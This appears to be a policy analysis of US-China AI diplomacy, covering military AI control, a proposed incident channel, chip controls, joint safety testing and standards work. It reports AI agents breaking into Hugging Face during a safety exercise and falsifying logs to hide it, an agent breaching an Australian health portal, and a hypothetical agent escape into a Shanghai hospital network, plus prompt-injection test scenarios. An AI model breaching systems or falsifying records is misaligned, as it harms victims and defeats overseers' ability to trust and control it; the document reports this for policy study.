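Taiwan's United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), reported that Washington and Beijing had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November. It said their teams had been working out the agenda and participants, in person and online, within the trade consultations. It also reported that the two sides had agreed in September to hold the dialogue in the fourth quarter, which would allow a meeting in December.

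Neither government appears to have published an account of a meeting on 27 November. That alone proves little, but the Chinese commerce ministry announced on 25 November that an agricultural trade working group had met in Beijing on the two previous days, according to World Journal's *川普喊做更多事* (2026). A similar announcement would have been normal if AI negotiators from the same trade teams had met that week. The two sides may have postponed the meeting or kept it quiet. They could also regard the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, although Yuyuan Tantian had expected detailed work that two presidents could hardly finish in an hour.

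Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, their fourth meeting of the year. Neither government seems to have announced an AI agenda for the meeting, and the preparations known so far mostly concern trade. A truce on tariffs and minerals expires on 10 January 2027, and both sides still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each other's goods. On 30 November three American government bodies warned companies about new Chinese regulations, and the Chinese commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

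A mutual slowdown of AI development is unlikely to be on the agenda of any direct talks. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, Chinese government advisers rejected calls by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI for more caution about the pace of development. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, put development above everything else, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. The speakers did favour working with the United States on safety risks.

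### Two accounts of human control

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

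China's account is broader and vaguer. Global Times (2026), citing Xinhua, reported that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He did not mention armed forces, and he described what the two countries should do, whereas Bessent reported something they had agreed.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
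|---|---|---|
| American account | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Humans take part in any military decision AI makes, and AI does not act alone in major operations |
| Chinese account | The same, in almost the same words | AI stays under human control; nothing specific about the military |
| Form | Written statements by both governments | A Treasury secretary's interview; a Chinese readout |

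VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the military understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and NDTV reported the day after the meeting that Washington had not yet published its own account. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, and the Chinese officials who wrote the readout may have chosen general words to keep their army's options open. Bessent may also have turned a general remark by Xi into a more definite commitment. Deciding between these explanations would require a text from both sides, like the one that came out of the Lima meeting.

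Even Bessent's version is hard to apply, because in the same interview he spoke first of "any" military decision and then of "major" operations. Some air defence systems can already fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, which the first wording would seem to forbid and the second might allow. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asked whether a human would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

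Both armed forces also have reasons to automate more. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He worried that commanders under wartime pressure would come to rely on a machine's recommendation unless certain decisions were clearly reserved for people. In the United States, War Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, according to Frudd, and two Senate bills meant to preserve human accountability in such systems have not passed.

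### How an incident channel would work

The governments have agreed to create a channel for AI incidents but have not published its rules. The outline below draws mainly on specialists' proposals.

In July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither breach involved China. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure instead. The Straits Times quoted him as saying it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

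Suppose, then, that an American company's agents escape from a test and enter the computer network of a hospital in Shanghai.

The American government would first have to learn of serious AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report them. The United States has no comprehensive federal law requiring such reports, though California passed a reporting requirement for large developers in 2025. A California state senator told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could move first on cooperation and build trust while Washington took longer. Gong Ke, who directs an institute on AI strategy in China, proposed at the Hong Kong forum safety standards and mandatory incident reports for AI like those in civil aviation.

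A company can report only the incidents it has noticed. According to OpenAI's technical report and coverage in Fortune, the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. A channel that relied on the developer would have carried no report until a week after the attack ended. In the Shanghai case, it would be more useful if Beijing could ask Washington, within hours, whether an unexplained intrusion came from an American AI system.

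Officials would then have to decide whether the event was serious enough to tell the other government. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the threshold to be serious physical or economic harm, for example from an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo thought unauthorised access to websites in either country was a likely trigger, which would cover far more events. The Hugging Face attack would probably meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. With a low threshold, officials could miss real emergencies among minor reports. With a high one, the two sides might never use the channel, and their staff would have no practice when a crisis came. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would also distinguish accidents during research from deliberate attacks with AI.

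Triolo suggested having dedicated technical staff, in existing AI safety bodies or in new regulators, assess the reports and answer the calls. They would need to tell a malfunctioning agent from a human hacker using AI tools, which diplomats on a telephone line can't do. Neither government has named an office to do this work. Most incidents could stay at that working level, but Sisson thought one affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly.

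The notice would have to include at least what happened, which system was responsible, whether it was still running and how to stop it. In the Shanghai case, Washington would also want to convince Beijing that the attack was an accident. That is the hardest part, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. Records from the company could help, but the agents in July had falsified logs, so even honest officials might pass on false evidence. Independent evidence from the victim's network would help both sides check the account. A warning sent before the victim notices would be more convincing than an explanation after an accusation, because an attacker has little reason to warn its target.

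Sharing useful details about an intrusion can reveal secrets. If Washington described how the agents got in, it could show Chinese hackers the same weakness, and if it described what the model can do, it could reveal a company's progress. Beijing would disclose something about its network monitoring by proving that it had spotted the intrusion. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Chan proposes "selective sharing", in which the two sides begin with limited information, including facts already public, and add more as trust grows. Governments could also send only the technical traces needed to recognise and block the agents, without the model's design.

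The channel could not prevent an accident, and it would help little if one government suspected the other of lying. But it might give officials in Beijing a reason to wait a few hours before retaliating, which would help considerably. Yuyuan Tantian's demand for consequences when a side fails to report looks unrealistic for now, since neither government has agreed to let anyone judge its conduct.

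### The chip rule of 16 November

In October 2022, the Biden administration introduced export controls that restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Chips determine how much computing a developer can use to train and run its models, and Chinese manufacturers cannot yet match the best American designs. Trump has allowed some sales under licence, and the most advanced chip that Chinese customers can buy is the H200, which AsiaOne calls Nvidia's second tier. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s while China tried to build its own chip industry.

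The sales rules did not stop Chinese companies from renting time on chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, including those in overseas data centres that rent to Chinese customers.

China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter. China's controls on minerals that American industry needs are an effective countermeasure. But by early December Beijing had extended its suspension of some of those controls until January, according to Sky News Arabia, which cited the Financial Times.

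Both governments continued the safety talks despite the chip dispute. Xi did not name the new rule in his reported remarks in Shenzhen, but NDTV read his call to keep disagreements from escalating as an allusion to it. Bessent told CNBC that an agreement on human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition". He also said the presidents had not discussed the allegations of Chinese espionage surrounding Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, which Beijing calls groundless.

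The separation depends heavily on the people involved. Bessent and He lead both the trade talks and the AI talks, and Bessent's department helped draft the latest curbs, according to NDTV. China has also broken off security talks over unrelated disputes. In July 2024, it suspended nuclear arms control talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. It could do the same to the AI dialogue after another chip rule, and the China Daily editorial already contains the argument for doing so.

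American officials also mix the two subjects when it suits them. In the CNBC interview, Bessent said that "any SI-based attack that you see" came from Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. But an American company's AI agents carried out the attacks on Hugging Face and the Australian portal, which specialists cite to explain why a channel is needed. If Washington treats dangerous AI as a Chinese problem, it will have trouble persuading Beijing to report its own accidents.

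### Direct talks and the wider forums

The Trump administration largely treats direct talks with China as a substitute for wider international ones. China pursues both, and its negotiators would like the direct talks to give other countries a voice.

The nuclear understanding is the best available test of whether a bilateral agreement makes a wider one easier, and the result is discouraging. Thirteen months after Lima, the United States voted against the UN resolution on nuclear command systems and China abstained. These votes don't show that the understanding had lapsed, because the resolution went further than what the two governments had agreed in Lima, and the US administration had changed in between. But neither government used the understanding as a basis for agreement with others.

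A bilateral channel might still help other countries if the two governments agree on a definition of an AI incident. They have the most advanced developers, so other states could adopt their threshold and reporting times instead of developing their own. Chan also argued at Brookings that official talks matter because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top" before they engage. Once Beijing has given it, Chinese experts may find it easier to speak frankly in other forums.

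The same arrangement could leave out the countries that most need warnings. Australia was a victim in 2026 but has no part in the channel, and an agent that escaped from an American or Chinese laboratory could just as easily enter a network in Kenya or Brazil. Those governments would have to rely on the company responsible, an ally or their own engineers to find out what had happened.

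## Safety testing and technical standards: where China is left out and where it takes part

China generally takes part in international AI safety work when the product is a report or a broad standard, but not when officials test models. Allied governments have exchanged testing methods since 2024, and their AI safety institutes test models together in a network that does not include China. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent offered Beijing in November 2026 would be new for the two governments. Chinese experts take part in the International AI Safety Report and in unofficial dialogues among scientists, and China votes on AI standards at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

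### The network of AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at Bletchley Park. Six months later in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union met without China and signed a statement of intent on AI safety science. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, also announced a network of institutes there, as TIME reported. Germany and Italy had signed the statement and might have joined the network, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) says that Raimondo and Antony Blinken confirmed Kenya as the last member in September.

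The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In the network's mission statement (2024), the members called themselves technical organisations. They had completed three joint tests by July 2025.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
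|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore and Britain |
| Models | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Unnamed |
| Languages | 14 in one of the tests | 10, including Mandarin and Cantonese | 9, including Mandarin |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | Requests involving privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards; cyber tasks | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, cyber tasks |

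The first exercise tested the institutes' methods more than the model. The institutes knew that leading models already scored near the maximum on two of the three benchmarks, but they wanted to see whether their results would match. On the mathematics problems, Singapore at first measured 89.9%, more than five points below the American result. The teams exchanged code and records and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and had extracted its final answers differently. After they fixed this, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the Americans and 94.8% for the British.

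The reading test produced a wider gap. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American test and 73.3 in the British one. The Americans let the model reason step by step and spent longer refining their instructions, while the British used basic instructions. Friendly institutes differed by almost ten points on the same model and questions, so American and Chinese testers could differ by as much and disagree in good faith about whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

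For the second exercise, the institutes translated 6,000 prompts and had AI models grade the answers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that reviewers who knew the languages found mistakes in the grading, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Australia reran the Mandarin tests to check whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

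The third exercise tested agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains what counted as safe behaviour. An agent should refuse if a user tells it to find a fake passport. If it opens a file containing a hidden instruction to send away the user's money, it should ignore the instruction and carry on with its task. If a user asks it to post messages and one contains a password, it should leave the password out or ask first. All the tools were simulated, so the agents could do no real harm.

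The agents did badly: in their best languages, the larger model passed about 57% of the tasks and the smaller one about 35%, while the best pass rates in an earlier exercise on ordinary conversation were about 99%. The two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were too lenient in most languages. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes the comparison between the two exercises as only indicative, because the set of tasks was small and the exercises used different models and topics.

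UK AISI also reports that in the cyber tests, doubling the amount of text an agent could process for each task produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test environment affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the agents failed, which may have made the agents look weaker than they were.

UK AISI's list of participants in the third exercise includes every member of the network except the United States, which had led the first exercise. The Trump administration took office between those two exercises. In June 2025 it renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the United States remained in the network.

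In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the network's title too, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) described it as part of a trend.

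The members met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first joint guidance. It advises independent testers on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping records, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In an accompanying article, Canada's institute argued that testers should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold sensitive details, such as test questions about chemical or biological weapons.

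### Why China is not a member

There is no official explanation for China's absence. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from a Stanford University project, calls the background "unclear" and lists three possible reasons that observers suggested privately. Bureaucratic friction may have slowed China in setting up an institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. Some Chinese experts did attend meetings in San Francisco as individuals.

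The first reason is less convincing in light of later events. China presented a counterpart institute in February 2025, yet the British lists of members from December 2025 and the Seoul meeting in 2026 still omit China. Neither China nor the network appears to have said whether China ever asked to join. The second reason fits the evidence best, because the membership grew out of the group that Britain formed without China at Bletchley Park. But American ministers also confirmed Kenya as a member, though it was not part of that group, so the organisers could have made an exception for China.

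Security does not fully explain China's exclusion either. The first two testing exercises used models that anyone could download and benchmarks that were mostly public, so Chinese testers could have learned little from them that they could not have found out alone. The case for exclusion is much stronger for tests involving biological weapons. A network that admitted China would have to keep those tests in a smaller group, as Britain did with the testing plan in 2023.

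### China's association

Chinese experts presented the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of existing bodies, in Paris on 11 February 2025, the second day of the summit. DigiChina lists eight bodies, including Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank on telecommunications. The association's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

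The most detailed study, Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), found that the association's main job was to represent China abroad. The association had no visible staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test models, although three of its members did. These members tested for content that the Chinese government considers harmful to the national image, and for dangers that Western testers worry about, such as advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of these tests sometimes unclear.

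The association's relationship with the state is also unclear. Fu Ying, who now heads a research centre at Tsinghua, said the government had supported its creation, but no ministry appears as its parent. The arrangement lets Chinese experts talk to foreign institutes without committing the government, and officials need not choose one Chinese institution over the others.

"Safety" comes before "development" in the English name and after it in the Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggest that this may be meant to stress safety to foreigners and development at home.

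The English and Chinese versions of the text that the association shared in Paris differ in a similar way. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's survival. The Chinese version calls for early warnings but does not mention thresholds. The English is more demanding because somebody must set a threshold and then act on it. Both versions propose scientific agreement on red lines and a UN-centred framework in which national institutes share good practice.

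Singer and colleagues think that Beijing backed the association mainly to take part in international discussions, and that the scientists involved sincerely worry about catastrophe. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people would be "eliminated" by AI if they did nothing about it. Eight months after the launch, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, still saw obstacles to turning such ambitions into influence.

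There have been few foreign partners so far. Singapore worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to try to provoke unsafe behaviour in models, and the British institute had earlier approached Chinese organisations, according to Singer and colleagues. The United States has put the Beijing academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organisations. That could make it harder for Americans to work with the association.

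### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio in Paris

Fu explained the association on 10 February at a forum the Tony Blair Institute held alongside the summit. She shared the panel with Bengio, who had just published the first full International AI Safety Report. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reports that she thanked him for the "very, very long" document, which was about 400 pages in Chinese, and said she had not finished reading it. The BBC called the exchanges heated, while Tsinghua CISS, the centre Fu heads, called the discussion lively.

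Asked why China had no AI safety institute, Fu said that the association was equivalent to one, and that China had chosen a network so that the many ministries, institutes and companies already working on the subject could all take part.

Fu and Bengio disagreed about open-source AI. Fu argued that publishing models lets more people find and fix their flaws, and that the secrecy of the big American companies was more worrying. Bengio replied that criminals could misuse open models, but conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT, whose code OpenAI has not released.

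Both points are sound because they concern different dangers. Openness helps outsiders find that a model leaks private data or gives bad medical advice. It doesn't help once a model can assist in building a weapon, since anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy. Fu's argument also suited China, whose leading companies mostly publish their models. Bengio had no comparable commercial interest, but his worry mattered more for models stronger than those available in early 2025.

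Fu blamed the United States for much of the difficulty of cooperation. Tsinghua CISS reports that she described American efforts to block Chinese technology as "poisoning the atmosphere" and called geopolitical interference a third level of AI risk, after the risks of using AI and of developing it. She also recalled a 2019 meeting in Beijing with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. She had told them that if countries used AI against each other, the machines would be more likely to win.

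### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio's report reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well developers can reduce them. Governments welcomed the idea for the report at Bletchley Park, and Britain pays for it. Its secretariat is based in the British AI Security Institute, according to IISD, a sustainable-development institute. The AI Security Institute therefore supports a report that has Chinese advisers while coordinating a testing network that does not include China.

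Several Chinese experts worked on the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the expert panel, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua was a senior adviser. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, was one of the writers.

Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD nominated panel members for the report's second edition, in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) lists China among them, along with Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan and Ukraine, but not the United States. According to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a blog that criticised the decision, Bengio confirmed that Washington had backed the first edition but declined to back the second. The American government does not seem to have published its reasons.

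A government gives up very little by nominating a panel member. The panel only gave technical feedback and endorsed no policy, and independent writers decided the report's content, so China's nomination does not commit it to accept the findings. The low stakes also make the American decision to stay out more surprising. That decision fits the administration's dislike of international work on AI risk. China's presence is an unlikely cause, since Chinese experts had also advised on the edition that Washington supported.

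### The Singapore Consensus and the scientists' dialogues

More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025, during a large AI research conference. The meeting produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May. Its planners included Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises China's State Council. Researchers from leading American companies also contributed.

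The participants divided safety research into three parts: assessing risks, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and controlling them after release. They also asked which research rivals could safely share. Competing aircraft makers exchange safety information because every crash hurts the whole industry, and the participants thought some AI research was similar. For example, research on how to verify a developer's claims about its system gives competitors little advantage. But the participants agreed only on what to study and did not set limits for any company or government.

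The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) ask for more. They bring together senior Western and Chinese scientists, including Yao, Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025.

In Beijing the scientists proposed red lines barring AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, or deceiving their creators. In Venice they asked governments to require developers to prove to their own national authorities that their systems would not cross those lines, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. They also wanted an international body to coordinate preparations for emergencies. Countries could enforce the rules on each other, for instance by admitting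 only compliant companies to their markets.

These statements are not binding, and scientists who attend such meetings probably worry more about AI than their colleagues do. Chinese participants may also be careful about what they sign, because their universities answer to the state. But the meetings have had some influence in China. Singer and colleagues trace the association partly to these contacts, and describe how an industry alliance guided by a Chinese ministry later produced its own version of the safety commitments companies had made in Seoul. Seventeen Chinese companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

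### How ISO writes a standard

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. They created it in 2017, and it held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. The American standards institute runs its secretariat, and its first chair, Wael Diab, worked for Huawei when he took the post. China and the United States are both participating members, which commits them to contributing and voting.

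The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It went through the stages that ISO uses for all its standards:

1. A member proposes a project. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve it, and in a committee of this size at least five must supply experts.
2. A working group writes the draft. National institutes nominate the experts, who act as individuals and work by consensus. ISO defines this as the absence of sustained opposition on important points, which need not mean unanimity.
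3. The committee circulates the draft to its members for comments, and the working group revises it.
4. All national members can vote on the revised draft over 12 weeks. To pass, it needs two-thirds of the votes of the participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. Abstentions do not count, nor do negative votes without technical reasons.
5. If the draft still needs technical changes, the members hold a final vote over eight weeks. They can then only accept or reject the text.

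If 40 participating members and nobody else vote on a draft, eleven votes against would defeat it, because that is more than a quarter of the votes. China and the United States each have one vote, so either would need ten allies to block a text and many more to pass one.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation that makes or uses AI must adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, monitor its systems and correct its mistakes. Auditors can then certify the organisation, and Anthropic was certified in January 2025. China has adopted the text as a national standard. The United States and China could both accept it easily because it describes how to manage AI and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. Auditors check that a company has assessed the risk of its model helping someone make a pathogen, but they do not test the model for that ability.

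ISO standards also have some indirect legal force, because World Trade Organization rules require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A country that ignores a standard can face a trade complaint, and companies whose products already meet it save money, so governments and firms have a reason to care who writes the first draft.

### Facial recognition at the ITU

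Western worries about China's role in standards bodies are mostly about the drafting stage, where sending more people and taking part persistently brings influence. The Chinese government treats standards as part of industrial policy, and some local governments have paid companies bonuses for leading international projects. Companies elsewhere usually have to justify the cost of sending engineers to meetings for years.

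In December 2019 the Financial Times, citing leaked documents, reported that Chinese companies including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing standards for facial recognition and video surveillance at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. Many governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia adopt ITU standards as policy, often because they lack the staff to write their own. Critics feared that these countries would adopt Chinese methods of watching the public along with the technical specifications. Some human rights specialists also objected that the proposals described uses for the technology, which they thought lawmakers should decide.

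The concern about Chinese companies' proposals at the ITU is reasonable, and the White House repeated it in its 2025 AI Action Plan. But a proposal must be adopted before it becomes a standard, and companies from every country try to write standards around their own products. American and European firms do much of their AI standards work at ISO and in industry groups, so Chinese firms face less opposition at the ITU. Sending more Western engineers to the meetings would probably change the drafts more than complaining about who submitted them.

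Chinese companies do not always support one another. In talks on 5G in 2016, the computer maker Lenovo backed a technical design favoured by the American chip company Qualcomm over one favoured by Huawei. When this became widely known in China two years later, people online called Lenovo unpatriotic, and its founder publicly defended its loyalty. The episode is evidence against a disciplined Chinese bloc, but the backlash might make a Chinese company hesitate to vote that way again.

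### Huawei and the IEEE

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based professional body, publishes research journals and writes standards, including those for Wi-Fi. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. The IEEE feared that sending an unpublished paper to a Huawei employee could count as exporting technology, so it told its journals not to use the company's staff as reviewers or editors. Huawei employees could remain members, submit papers and take part in standards meetings.

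Chinese scientists protested. Zhang Haixia, a professor at Peking University, resigned from the boards of two IEEE journals, and a Chinese computer society suspended contact with one IEEE branch. In early June, days after the restriction became public, the IEEE lifted it, saying the Commerce Department had clarified the rules.

The same uncertainty affected standards bodies for longer. Some American companies were unsure whether they could legally discuss technical details in meetings that Huawei attended, so they said less or stayed away, while Huawei kept contributing. For a year, restrictions meant to weaken Huawei instead weakened the American side in some of these discussions. In June 2020 the Commerce Department changed its rules so that American companies could share certain technology with Huawei to develop standards.

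Export rules could also complicate safety work. Zhipu AI, which made the safety commitments in Seoul, has been on the US Entity List since January 2025. An American tester who wanted to compare methods with Zhipu or the Beijing academy would first have to ask a lawyer which information the rules cover. Published material is generally exempt, but an unpublished method for bypassing a model's safeguards may not be.

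### What a shared frontier safety standard would need

A standard for frontier models would have to specify which abilities are too dangerous, how to detect them and what the developer must do next, none of which ISO/IEC 42001 specifies. Chinese and Western institutions have developed some of these parts, but mostly separately.

| What the standard needs | What exists | China's part |
|---|---|---|
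| A definition of the models covered | The Bletchley Declaration's description, with no fixed threshold | Endorsed it |
| A list of unacceptable dangers | The severe risks named by ministers in Seoul; the scientists' red lines | The government did not endorse the first; Chinese scientists signed the second |
| Comparable test methods | The institute network's guidance and joint tests | Not a member; Chinese bodies run their own tests |
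| Thresholds for action | Limits that companies set for themselves | Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax joined the Seoul commitments; 17 firms signed a Chinese version |
| Checks by outsiders | National institutes, with voluntary access to many models | No known arrangement with Western institutes |
| Rules for managing the work | ISO/IEC 42001 | Voted on it as a member and adopted it |

Test methods seem the easiest part to share. American and Chinese testers could repeat the November 2024 exercise, running the same harmless questions on the same open model and comparing their records until they understood every difference. Neither side would have to share secrets, and without this exercise neither could interpret the other's results. The network could also submit its published guidance to SC 42, where China would have a vote. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*,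 Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) proposed that members first agree among themselves on some safety practices, particularly on the frameworks in which companies describe their own limits.

Thresholds would be harder to agree on. A limit that one country's leading model already exceeds would hurt that country's competitiveness, so each government would judge a proposed limit partly by whose products it affected. Outside checks raise the security problem again, because tests of dangerous abilities reveal sensitive information. Canada's idea of publishing methods and withholding sensitive content would help. Each side could test its own models on its own secret questions, following common rules, and report whether they passed, but the other side would still have to trust the result.

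The two sides also mean different things by safety. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and Chinese rules for public chatbots concentrate on politically sensitive content. Western governments would reject an international test that failed a model for criticising the Communist Party. Drafters of a shared test could avoid this dispute by covering only a few dangers that both sides already recognise, such as help with biological weapons, and leaving the rest to national law.

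ISO is also slow, usually taking about three years to produce a standard, and developers release several generations of models in that time. SC 42 could set the testing procedure and leave the test questions and limits to a smaller body that revised them every few months. That body would need Chinese and American members with access to sensitive tests, an arrangement that neither the institute network nor ISO currently provides.

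## The arguments for and against working with China, tested on the cases

A shared standard for frontier models would need American and Chinese experts to work together, and people disagree about whether they should. Opponents say that engagement makes Beijing look respectable, leaks valuable knowledge and yields promises that nobody can check. Many of them want democracies to secure their lead before they negotiate. Supporters answer that a rule leaves much of the danger in place if one of the two leading developers ignores it. Some specialists would work with China only on subjects that reveal little valuable knowledge.

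### Democracies first

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made the fullest case for putting democracies first. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply chain, build powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Under his plan, its adversaries would eventually do better to accept those terms than to keep competing. China would therefore enter negotiations last, with little bargaining power.

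Anthropic, Dario Amodei's company, pressed for the chip controls in Washington. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company to a Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China's Communist Party close the gap. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that democracies already held a substantial lead in computing power and mainly had to avoid squandering it. A month later, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei still described cooperation mostly as an alliance of like-minded democracies.

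By September, Amodei wanted talks with Beijing as well. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that he had changed his mind about the speed of AI development because AI was increasingly building its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

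His ideas for an agreement with China have four levels, from a ban on AI help for biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. The middle two are testing powerful models before release and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Amodei's September essay changes the order of events more than the goal. In 2024 he expected China to give up competing before it shared in the benefits, whereas he now wants to negotiate while the competition continues. He still thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and he does not want American companies to slow down alone. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to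 act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. Two months later, Washington restricted Chinese use of foreign data centres. In November, Amodei (2026) summed up his position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as pursuing coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

His two timetables don't fit together well. He fears that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, but he expects a wider American lead to make it possible to negotiate limits over three to five years. He partly resolves this by starting with narrow agreements now, but the speed limit, which addresses the danger that worries him most, would probably come late.

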